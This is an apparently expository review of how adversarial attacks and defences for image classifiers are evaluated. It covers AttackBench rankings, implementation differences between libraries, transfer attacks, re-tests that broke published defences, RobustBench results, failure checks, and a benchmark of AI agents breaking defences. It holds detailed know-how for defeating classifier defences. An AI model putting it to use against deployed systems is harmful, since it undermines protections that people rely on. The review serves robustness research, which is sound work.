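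Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unattacked images and ρ_a(ε) its accuracy under attack a at budget ε. The area under the accuracy curve is

A_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀.

This area is simply the average perturbation that the attack needs. An image that the model got wrong from the start counts as 0, and an image that needs more than ε₀ counts as ε₀. Cinà and colleagues then combine all the attacks by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. They set ε₀ to the budget at which this combined attack leaves no correct answers. If A* is the area for the combined attack, the local optimality of attack a on the model is

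ξ_a = (ρε₀ − A_a) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest perturbations any attack finds are 1, 2 and 4 steps of 1/255. Then ε₀ is 4 and A* is 7/3. An attack that needs 1, 3 and 5 steps has an area of 8/3, because the 5 counts as 4. Its local optimality is (4 − 8/3) / (4 − 7/3) = 80%. An attack that always matched the best known perturbation would score 100%.

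The combined attack in AttackBench is a stricter standard than the Pareto Ensemble Attack that Sheatsley and colleagues used. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, the AttackBench combination reduces accuracy to 0%, while the Pareto Ensemble Attack reduces it only to 50%.

Attacks with high local optimality can still differ substantially in the perturbation they need. If a model with perfect accuracy has an ε₀ of 20/255 and the combined attack needs 2/255 on average, an attack with a local optimality of 97% needs about 2.5/255, which is 27% more. A few images that are hard to attack are enough to make ε₀ this large.

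AttackBench's main ranking is based on global optimality, which is the mean of an attack's local optimality over all the models. One unusual model can dominate this mean. With the perturbation limited per pixel value, as in most of the studies so far, one version of FAB beat PDPGD on four of the five CIFAR-10 models. But FAB failed almost completely on the fifth, so its average was 78.3%, compared with 90.8% for PDPGD. Seeing how a defence affects the ranking therefore requires the results for individual models.

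### White-box rankings on individual models

The table gives each attack's local optimality on four of the CIFAR-10 models, with the same limit on how much each pixel value can change. For each attack, it uses the implementation that scored best on the undefended model, since a researcher who tested on that model would probably have chosen it. The first defended model uses adversarial training with additional data. The second uses confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a variant that also teaches the model to be less confident about attacked images. The third keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the model responds to nearby images.

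| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training, extra data | Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | Hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 99.5% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| APGD | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 83.5% |
| FAB | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| FMN | 97.0% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 81.1% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 81.9% |
| PDPGD | 96.4% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
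| Trust region | 84.9% | 92.1% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| DeepFool | 67.0% | 59.7% | 27.0% | 0.9% |
| C&W | 61.0% | 94.9% | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 60.3% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| BB | 3.9% | 19.3% | 90.7% | 6.6% |

APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and its targeted form tries several specific wrong classes and keeps the best result. BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps. FMN and PDPGD reduce the size of the perturbation as they search, and the trust region attack limits each step to a distance over which the gradient should be reliable. BB starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original image.

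The ranking of attacks on the model with extra data is much the same as on the undefended model, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation falls to 0.78 for the confidence-calibrated model and 0.60 for the model with hidden gradients. The seven attacks that lead on the undefended model all score at least 87% on both adversarially trained models. Choosing targeted APGD because it ranks first on the undefended model would also have worked well on the defended models, where no implementation beat it by more than three points.

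The ranking is less stable among the best attacks. For the six that do best on the undefended model, the correlation falls to 0.55 on the model with extra data and 0.26 on the confidence-calibrated one. These six are within four points of each other on all three models, so their exact order usually matters little.

Some of the changes lower in the ranking are very large, and they occur between defended models as well as between defended and undefended ones. C&W scores 94.9% on one adversarially trained model and 0.6% on the other. The rankings on those two models correlate at only 0.67, which is lower than either one's correlation with the ranking on the undefended model. BB's rise from last place to seventh is probably due to a fault in how it ran. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed eventually, but BB succeeded on only 7.7% of images against the undefended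 model and on 92% against the confidence-calibrated one.

FAB and DeepFool fail on the model with hidden gradients because they use the gradient to estimate where the boundary between classes lies and then jump towards it. If the gradient is misleading, they land far beyond the boundary. FAB still fooled this model on 99.9% of images, but with perturbations so much larger than necessary that its local optimality was 0.6%. APGD takes many small steps and shortens them when it stops making progress, which may be why it did better. A researcher could not have predicted FAB's failure from its results on the undefended model.

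Two attacks can also tie on an undefended model but differ greatly on some defended ones. When the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), targeted APGD and ALMA tie for first place on the undefended model, with 98.9%. Both stay above 97% on the model with extra data. On the confidence-calibrated model, APGD scores 92.0% and ALMA 62.5%, which puts ALMA 30th of 42 implementations. On the model with hidden gradients, APGD scores 93.9% and ALMA 37.6%.

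When the limit is instead on the number of values changed (the ℓ0 norm), the ranking hardly changes. Of six implementations, σ-zero ranks first and PDPGD last on all five models, and the full order is the same on the confidence-calibrated model as on the undefended one. There are too few attacks to conclude much, but the result suggests that a large enough lead can survive even an unusual defence.

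For white-box attacks, testing on an undefended model is a fair way to discard weak attacks before moving on to ordinary adversarially trained models, but a poor way to choose between the leading ones. It also cannot show which of the leading attacks will fail on an unfamiliar defence. Cinà and colleagues found that no single attack matched the combined one, and they recommend running several. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, they also advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. This advice seems less urgent when attacks are limited in how much they can change each pixel value, because two versions of APGD lead the CIFAR-10 ranking in that setting and AutoAttack already includes APGD.

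### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's score can depend more on the software that implements it than on the model it attacks. With a limit on the sum of all the changes to the pixel values (the ℓ1 norm), the original code for APGD has a global optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has about 26%. On the undefended model alone, the two score 96% and 12%. The original code scores at least 83% on all five models, so the defences lower its score far less than switching to ART does.

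Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starting points. ART starts the attack from five points at each budget, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 requests before the search reaches the smaller budgets. The low score therefore reflects ART's default settings under that limit, and the same code might do much better with a higher limit or a single start.

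On ImageNet, with a limit on how much each pixel value can change, the original APGD code scores only 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in AdvLib, another library. The two use different losses by default. A paper that reports only "APGD" omits which implementation it used, and that can determine where the attack ranks.

A defence can also change the ranking of different implementations of the same attack. On the undefended model, AdvLib's PGD scores 96.9% and ART's 77.4%. On the adversarially trained model with extra data, ART's version is slightly ahead, at 96.8% to 95.9%. The step size may explain this. Very small perturbations are enough to fool undefended models, and an attack whose steps are larger than the perturbation it needs will keep overshooting. Defended models require larger perturbations, so the same steps may be about right. Some changes in the ranking of attacks could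 therefore come from the libraries' default settings rather than from the attacks themselves.

Comparisons between the lowest-ranked implementations in AttackBench may mean little, whatever the model. For example, the TorchAttacks version of APGD queried the undefended model only once per image and never computed a gradient. It was counted as successful on 5.2% of images, presumably those the model already misclassified. By the definition of local optimality it should score zero, but its published score is 66.0%, higher than FGSM's 56.2%. AttackBench must therefore have treated its failed images in a way that doesn't follow the definition.

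### Transfer attacks at 16/255

The review of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues allows a similar comparison for attackers without access to the target. They ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255, mostly using an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The largest comparable group consists of 27 gradient-based attacks, which differ in how they compute and combine the surrogate's gradients.

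These 27 attacks score between 7.5% and 68.4% on an undefended vision transformer (ViT), a type of network very different from the surrogate, and between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained model. The defence apparently narrows the range from 61 points to ten. The table shows eight of the 27, followed by two attacks of other kinds.

| Attack | Undefended VGG-16 | Undefended ViT | Adversarially trained model |
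|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 42.9% |
| GAA | 84.6% | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |

The narrow range of these scores does not show that the attacks are nearly equal against this defence, because the scores include the model's benign error, which Wang and colleagues do not report. That error is probably no higher than about 38%, because the weakest attack in the whole review scored 38.4% on this model. If it is 38%, the 27 attacks added between 1.7 and 11.7 points, and the best added about seven times as much as the worst. If it is 30%, they added between 9.7 and 19.7 points, and the best added only about twice as much.

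The 27 attacks rank in nearly the same order on the ViT and the adversarially trained model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That is surprisingly high, given that 17 of the attacks are within 2.4 points of each other on the defended model. If those small differences were mostly chance, the two orders would not match so well. The correlation between VGG-16 and the defended model is 0.94, while that between VGG-16 and the ViT, both undefended, is 0.92. For attacks of this one kind, the ranking changed no more between an undefended model and the defended one than between the two undefended models.

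As with white-box attacks, the rankings agree less on the strongest attacks. The five best attacks on the defended model are all among the six best on the ViT, but the correlation within those six is 0.09. MEF leads the ViT ranking by 18 points but comes fourth on the defended model, two points behind GRA. The four strongest attacks on the defended model all use gradients from points around the current image. MEF and PGN use them to find regions where the loss stays high, and GRA and GAA combine the gradients of neighbouring points.

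An attack's success on the surrogate does not predict its success on the defended model. Eight of the 27 attacks fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on every image, but none of them scored above 43.6% on the defended model. GAA fooled the surrogate on 95.5% of images, the lowest rate of any multi-step attack, but came second on the defended model. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that its perturbations are too specific to the surrogate to work on other models.

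The order is less reliable when the attacks work in different ways. OPS, which randomly varies both the image and the surrogate's input, beats DRA on all eight undefended networks in the review, but DRA leads by almost ten points on the adversarially trained model. DRA retrains the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients follow the way real images of each class vary. This may make the surrogate behave more like a defended model, which would make the attack more effective against a defended target.

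CDTP, which trains a generator, is a more extreme case. It fools VGG-16 on 99.2% of images, more than any of the 27 gradient-based attacks, but ten of those attacks exceed its 42.1% success rate on the adversarially trained model. Fenaux and colleagues found correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 between undefended and defended targets, probably because they mixed such different methods.

Which of two transfer attacks is stronger also depends on the type of defence. DI, which resizes the image at random, beats TI, which smooths the gradient, on all eight undefended networks. On the adversarially trained model they are almost level, at 41.4% for DI and 41.7% for TI. TI is well ahead on DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the picture before classifying it, with 32.3% to DI's 19.9%. On HGD, which instead cleans the picture with a network trained to remove perturbations, DI leads by 42.0%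 to 25.4%.

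## Defences whose advantage vanished and defences whose advantage lasted

TI's success rate against the high-level guided denoiser (HGD) was only 25.4% because TI was the wrong attack to use, not because HGD is hard to fool. In 2018, a white-box attack with an eighth of TI's perturbation budget reduced the accuracy of an HGD-protected classifier to 0%. A low success rate against any defended model could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is unsuitable, and researchers have often credited the defence when the attack was the cause.

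### What an attack can prove

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out the logic. Let E be the share of images for which some permitted change causes an error, and let E_a be the share for which attack a finds such a change. Every image that the attack turns into an error also counts towards E, so

E_a ≤ E, and therefore 1 − E ≤ 1 − E_a.

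The left side of the second inequality is the model's true robust accuracy, and the right side is its accuracy under attack a. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A bug, a poor step size or an unsuitable surrogate lowers E_a and makes the defence look better. Uesato and colleagues call E − E_a the model's obscurity to the attack. It is the share of images for which a successful change exists but the attack misses it.

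The TRADES model from the survey kept 78.68% accuracy under SSAH but only 53.08% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget, so at least about 25 points of its accuracy under SSAH came from SSAH failing to find adversarial examples.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's robustness, and for an undefended model that bound is usually already at or near zero. RobustBench lists an ordinary Wide ResNet with 94.78% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison with such a model comes from the defended model, whose accuracy a better attack may still lower. Later attacks can therefore reduce the defence's measured advantage but not increase it. This holds only if the attack on the undefended model is strong too. If both models face a weak attack, as in some of the survey's transfer results, the measured gap could be too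 large or too small.

### Defences tested with images made for another model

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences. For each one, the table gives its accuracy when they repeated the original kind of test, under the same conditions for all five, and its lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original kind of test | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
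| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (HGD) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% |

Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some fine detail, and proponents of JPEG compression as a defence hoped it would also remove the attacker's changes. Because the compression step has no usable gradient, they prepared attack images on the undefended classifier and then gave them to the defended one. Compression spoiled some of these images, which had been fitted to a classifier that receives uncompressed pictures. Uesato and colleagues instead attacked the whole system, including the compression step, with a method that estimates the gradient from the system's outputs, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

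HGD could have been tested directly, because gradients pass easily through its denoising network. Its designers described one of their tests as white-box, but they too had used adversarial images made against the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single model, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to make each image more typical before classifying it. A related proposal uses the same kind of model to detect attacks by flagging images that look improbable. This detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered ones. Uesato and colleagues then changed the attack to produce misclassified images that also looked probable, and the detector caught none of them.

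The gradient-free attack that had worked on JPEG compression and PixelDefend was less effective against adversarial training. It left the adversarially trained model with 51% accuracy, slightly more than PGD did, and fooled the model on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. The two attacks search in quite different ways but found nearly the same weaknesses. Other weaknesses may exist, but the two results would probably have differed more if the model's gradients had been hidden.

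Transfer attacks from undefended surrogates also did badly against adversarially trained models, as the experiments on 181 models showed, but those models kept much of their advantage when the surrogate was a better match. HGD and a good adversarially trained model both resist images made for an undefended classifier, so testing on those images can't show the difference between them. Only the adversarially trained model also resists an attack made for it.

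In 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. It tested each defended model on attack images prepared on an undefended one. Carlini objected to this the same year in *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. He also found faulty implementations that made the attacks look weaker than they were, and criticised DeepSec for averaging a defence's results over many attacks instead of reporting its result against the most effective one.

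### Average and worst-case scores

The objection to averages applies equally to a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. The attackers had no access to the defended models and did not know which defence they would face. The organisers scored each defence by how many correct answers it gave across all the attacks, which is equivalent to ranking defences by average accuracy.

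Suppose one defence has 95% accuracy against each of 99 attacks and 0% against one more, while another has 60% against all 100. The first defence has the higher average accuracy, 94% compared with 60%, but an attacker who can choose the best attack will fool it on every image and the second defence on only 40%. Adding more weak attacks to the test would raise the first defence's average without making it safer.

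HGD won the competition, with strong results against more than 100 attacks. Random resizing and padding, combined with ensemble adversarial training, came second. When Uesato and colleagues tested these two defensive ideas without any adversarial training, accuracies fell to 0% and about 1%. A defence's average result across the competition's attacks estimates how it will do against someone who picks an attack without knowing anything about the defence, and Uesato and colleagues accept that the competition produced progress against such attackers. The average is of very little use for predicting how a defence will do against attackers who know which defence they face.

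### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

By 2020 most designers of defences knew about this problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defences published at three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got around all of them.

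The table shows five of the thirteen defences, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget differs between some of them, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with rejection | 30% | 11% |
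| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer. This hides the model's gradients, and FAB failed on this kind of defence in *AttackBench*. The model's errors remain, and an attack that measures the model's average behaviour around a point can find them. The defended model did much worse than the same kind of model with adversarial training alone.

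The other failures had more ordinary causes. The error-correcting codes defence combines many two-way classifiers into a vote. Its paper included no adaptive test, and some of the model's calculations made its gradients unreliable. The ensemble diversity paper used several attacks, but they were closely related and all stopped after ten small steps. Taking more and larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 10% and required no new technique. The attack used to test asymmetrical adversarial training targeted all of the defence's detectors at once, although it needed to fool only one.

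Mixup inference shows why the choice of baseline matters. This defence blends the input with randomly chosen images several times and averages the model's predictions. The designers' adaptive attack did not properly account for the random blending, and a re-test lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%. The model had also been adversarially trained, which gave 42.5% on its own, so the re-test reduced the blending's apparent gain from 14.5 percentage points to 1.4. Comparing the defended model only with an undefended one would make the blending look more useful than it was.

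Adding a new defence to adversarial training can make a model less robust. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds the changes that fool the model. If the new defence obstructs that attack, the model trains on easy examples and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues think this explains their result for ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture. A model trained with ME-Net alone kept 15% accuracy under attack at 8/255. They accept that this model had become somewhat robust, because removing the reconstruction step did not help the attack. But a model that combined ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

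All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but this doesn't show how often defences fail in general, because the sample was chosen for variety. It included several unusual designs and left out most of the many variants of ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues also don't dismiss the ideas behind the defences, some of which might help in another form. The failures are still strong evidence that published tests can miss weaknesses, because nearly all these papers had included an adaptive attack and passed expert review. Twelve of the thirteen groups of designers replied and confirmed the new results.

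Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence is therefore only a first check, and no single strategy in their study would have been enough to break all thirteen defences.

### What has lasted

In the same year, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack. Almost all the accuracies were lower than published, but only 13 models lost more than ten percentage points. The others kept most of their claimed advantage.

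The model of Mądry and colleagues has been tested the longest. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that by about two points, to 44.04% on RobustBench. The table compares this model with the best current ones and their undefended counterparts, using the lowest known accuracy for each. The ImageNet figures come from RobustBench's published collection of models, maintained by Croce and colleagues.

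| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Added error (points) | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | | |
| Undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8 | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 | 49% |
| Best defended model, Wide ResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 | 21% |
| **ImageNet, 4/255** | | | | |
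| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% | 76.5 | 100% |
| Most robust defended ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 29.1 | 45% |
| Best defended model, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 | 24% |

These figures date from spring 2026 and were probably still current late in the year, because new entries have become rare. The leading models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the collection held 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in April, the same number as in the study Bunzel published in July. Across those 98 models, average accuracy is 87.49% without an attack and 53.44% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack adds 34 points of error on average, close to the 35.6 points that A³ added on the 35 defended models tested by Liu and colleagues.

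Much of the progress since 2017 has come from larger networks and more training images. The best CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training images. White-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, still overturn about a fifth of its correct answers with changes of at most 8/255. Even so, its advantage over an undefended model is very large and has lasted so far.

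The 98 models also include some that have lost their advantage. Four are less than 2% accurate under attack, hardly better than an undefended model, and a k-winners-take-all model is 7.40% accurate. The next lowest accuracy is 29.35%. This gap suggests that a defence on the leaderboard has either made the network substantially more robust or mainly made its weaknesses harder to find.

### Gains that disappeared from the leaderboard

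RobustBench gives two figures for each CIFAR-10 model: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has reported. The two are the same for 82 of the 98 models and differ by less than 0.4 points for another 12. Other attacks lowered the accuracy of the remaining four by a further 2.2 to 11.1 points.

One of the four is the k-winners-take-all model, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Each of the other three adds a component to an adversarially trained model that RobustBench lists separately, so comparing the two shows what the component contributed.

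| Added component | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on Wide ResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, and a neural ODE block replaces part of the network with the solution of a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, adding one of these components improved the base model's robustness by between one and five points. Under the stronger attacks, all three models are less robust than their base models. The first of the three achieved the 75.28% that Bunzel still gives as the best result on CIFAR-10, but it is now in second place. It scored 1.6 points above its base model under AutoAttack and scores 0.6 points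 below it under the stronger attacks.

The re-tests may be slightly unfair to the components, because they used attacks designed or selected for the combined models, while the base models may not have received the same attention. But the base models are standard networks with adversarial training, the kind on which AutoAttack has been most reliable. A³ lowered its results by only 0.1 points on average. PGD with 100 steps, a much simpler attack, also comes fairly close. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that the accuracies of eleven defended ImageNet models at 4/255 were 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

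Researchers disagree about whether the testing of defences can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues say that no automatic tool will ever be enough. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. Many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious images, are outside its scope. Croce and colleagues reply that adaptive attacks are slow to design and hard to compare, and that a standard attack is usually accurate if a benchmark excludes the designs most likely to defeat it. The leaderboard mostly supports Croce and colleagues on ordinary adversarial training, but it supports Tramèr and colleagues when a designer has added something new and claims a gain of a few points, because AutoAttack's error can then be larger than the gain.

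An unchanged figure on the leaderboard may also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack. Certainty also requires a lower bound on robust accuracy, which comes from proving mathematically, for each image counted, that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has such proofs for 32.24% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 images. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly. The leading models, which lack such proofs, sacrifice far less accuracy on unattacked images.

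### Checks for a failed attack

Without such proofs, researchers look for signs that an attack has failed because the attack itself is flawed. A basic control is to run the same attack, with the same code and budget, on a similar undefended model. If it fails there too, the problem lies in the attack. This control would have exposed the version of APGD in *AttackBench* that queried the model once per image and never computed a gradient.

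Testing an attack on the undefended model is a necessary control because it shows whether the code works, but an attack that passes may still not suit the defence. The images used against HGD, for example, would have passed easily because they had been prepared on an undefended classifier.

Comparison with an undefended model also shows how much of an advantage there is to explain. One of the thirteen defences compresses images to protect them against attacks that change only a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool it. That figure means little alone, but an earlier study had needed 15 pixels for an undefended model, so the defence had achieved nothing.

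Another check is to increase the budget until the attack has to succeed. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale. A classifier with fixed behaviour gives every grey picture the same label, which is right for only one image in ten if there are ten equally common classes. True robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10%, so the attack used in the paper had failed. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of a speech-recognition defence because the original attack did not always succeed even with no limit on the changes.

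Comparing attacks with different access to the model can reveal the same fault. If a query attack does better than a white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading. On the k-winners-take-all model, repeated runs of Square Attack helped lower accuracy below the level AutoAttack had reached. On the adversarially trained model of Uesato and colleagues, the gradient-free attack found almost no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

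Running the attack for longer also helps. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the final figure depends on the stopping point as much as on the defence. The ensemble diversity defence would have failed this check, because its accuracy kept falling as the attack took more and larger steps.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six measurements that a program can make during an attack:

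- whether the gradients are missing or zero;
- whether the loss changes erratically around the image;
- whether the attack found an error on the way but returned a different image;
- whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped;
- whether the attack fooled a surrogate but not the target;
- whether it fails even with an unlimited budget.

Each problem needs a different fix. For example, an attacker can get around missing gradients with a smoother substitute or a query attack, while an unfinished search just needs more steps.

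AutoAttack also has a simpler warning, which RobustBench records for some CIFAR-10 models. Among these, the leaderboard marks only two as possibly unreliable, the neural ODE model and the k-winners-take-all model. Their accuracy later fell the most, by 7.1 and 11.1 points. The two MeanSparse models had no warning and lost 2.2 and 3.1 points. Automatic warnings therefore seem good at catching large failures, but a small false gain can fail to trigger any of them.

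### Whether AI agents can find the attacks

Most defences will never be properly tested if an expert has to design a new attack for each one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within the budget and fool the defended model. It can write and run programs and make unlimited attempts.

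Carlini and colleagues searched for defences in almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. They selected 211 varied defences with public code but could not get most of them to run. The first version of the benchmark contained 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which rewrites real ideas as short, clear programs. An attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

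In that first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most research defences, 11 of 51, and 13 of the 24 course exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the exercises but only about one in eight of the research defences. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and that all the agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The agents used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks, so 37% probably understates what agents could break at the end of 2026.

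The combined figure uses the strongest attack that any agent found for each defence, because a single attack gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness. It is seven points higher than the result for Opus 4, the best single agent, so some defences that held against Opus 4 fell to a weaker model. Human experts also find that a defence can withstand one attack and fall to another.

The defences that the agents did not break are not necessarily strong. Carlini and colleagues recorded how far each agent got through four stages of the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it had a working model to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library,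 because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. The outdated library protected these defences through obscurity and did not affect how the classifiers respond to altered images.

Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench counts as broken only if its accuracy falls below 46.8%, and no known attack at 8/255 gets it below 73.71%. Even the model of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%, stays just above its threshold of 43.6%. The benchmark includes only one or a few defences of this type, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. For the remaining defences, a list of which ones the agents broke is more useful than the percentage, because each success permanently lowers the upper bound on that defence's accuracy, while a failure doesn't change it.

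## How much more an attacker must spend

With full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 8/255, attackers can make an undefended CIFAR-10 model misclassify every image and the best defended one misclassify about a quarter. Even if no later attack does better, this gap does not measure how much harder the defended model is to attack, because an attacker who fails on an image at 8/255 might succeed at 9/255 or need 30/255. Similarly, if the first 1,000 queries fail, the attacker might need 2,000 or a million.

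### Cost at a fixed success rate

The alternative is to choose a success rate and compare what an attacker has to spend to reach it. Let c₀(s) be the smallest cost at which an attack reaches success rate s on the undefended model, and c₁(s) the smallest cost on the defended one. The defence then multiplies the attacker's cost by

R(s) = c₁(s) / c₀(s).

A defence can force an attacker to use a larger perturbation, more queries, more computing time or more money. For example, UAP did slightly better at 16/255 against Djilani and colleagues' defended ResNet-50 than at 4/255 against the undefended one, so it needed a perturbation a little under four times as large to do equally well against the defended model.

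Two defences can look equally strong at one limit on attempts and still differ greatly in how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker can attack each image repeatedly, and each attempt on the undefended model succeeds independently with probability p = 0.5. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Defence A lowers p to 0.05 on every image. Defence B protects 60% of the images completely and does nothing for the other 40%.

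| | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 10 attempts | 99.9% | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Attempts needed for a 30% success rate | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Attempts needed for a 90% success rate | 4 | 45 | No number is enough |

The two defences look the same in a test that stops after ten attempts. Reaching a 30% success rate takes more attempts against Defence A, but reaching 90% takes more against Defence B. The lower rate may be enough for an attacker who wants any one of many pictures to get through, but not for one who needs a particular picture to get through.

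A better attack may reach the same success rate while spending less, so a measured c₁(s) is only an upper bound on what an attacker must spend.

### Accuracy curves for image classifiers

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, recommended reporting two curves instead of a single accuracy figure. The first plots a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. The second plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, with the budget fixed. A defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps is more resistant than one that does so after 10.

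They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For attacks that work with a fixed budget, they searched for the smallest budget that fooled the model on each image. The median of these budgets is roughly the budget at which the model gets half the images wrong. The table gives this median for an undefended ResNet-56 and for a Wide ResNet with PGD-based adversarial training.

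| Attack | Median perturbation, undefended | Median perturbation, defended | Factor | Accuracy at 8/255, undefended | Accuracy at 8/255, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 1.3/255 | 9.9/255 | 8 | 21.6% | 56.0% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.5/255 | 7.7/255 | 15 | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| NATTACK, queries | 0.5/255 | 7.7/255 | 15 | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| NES, queries | 1.0/255 | 12.2/255 | 12 | 0.0% | 65.5% |
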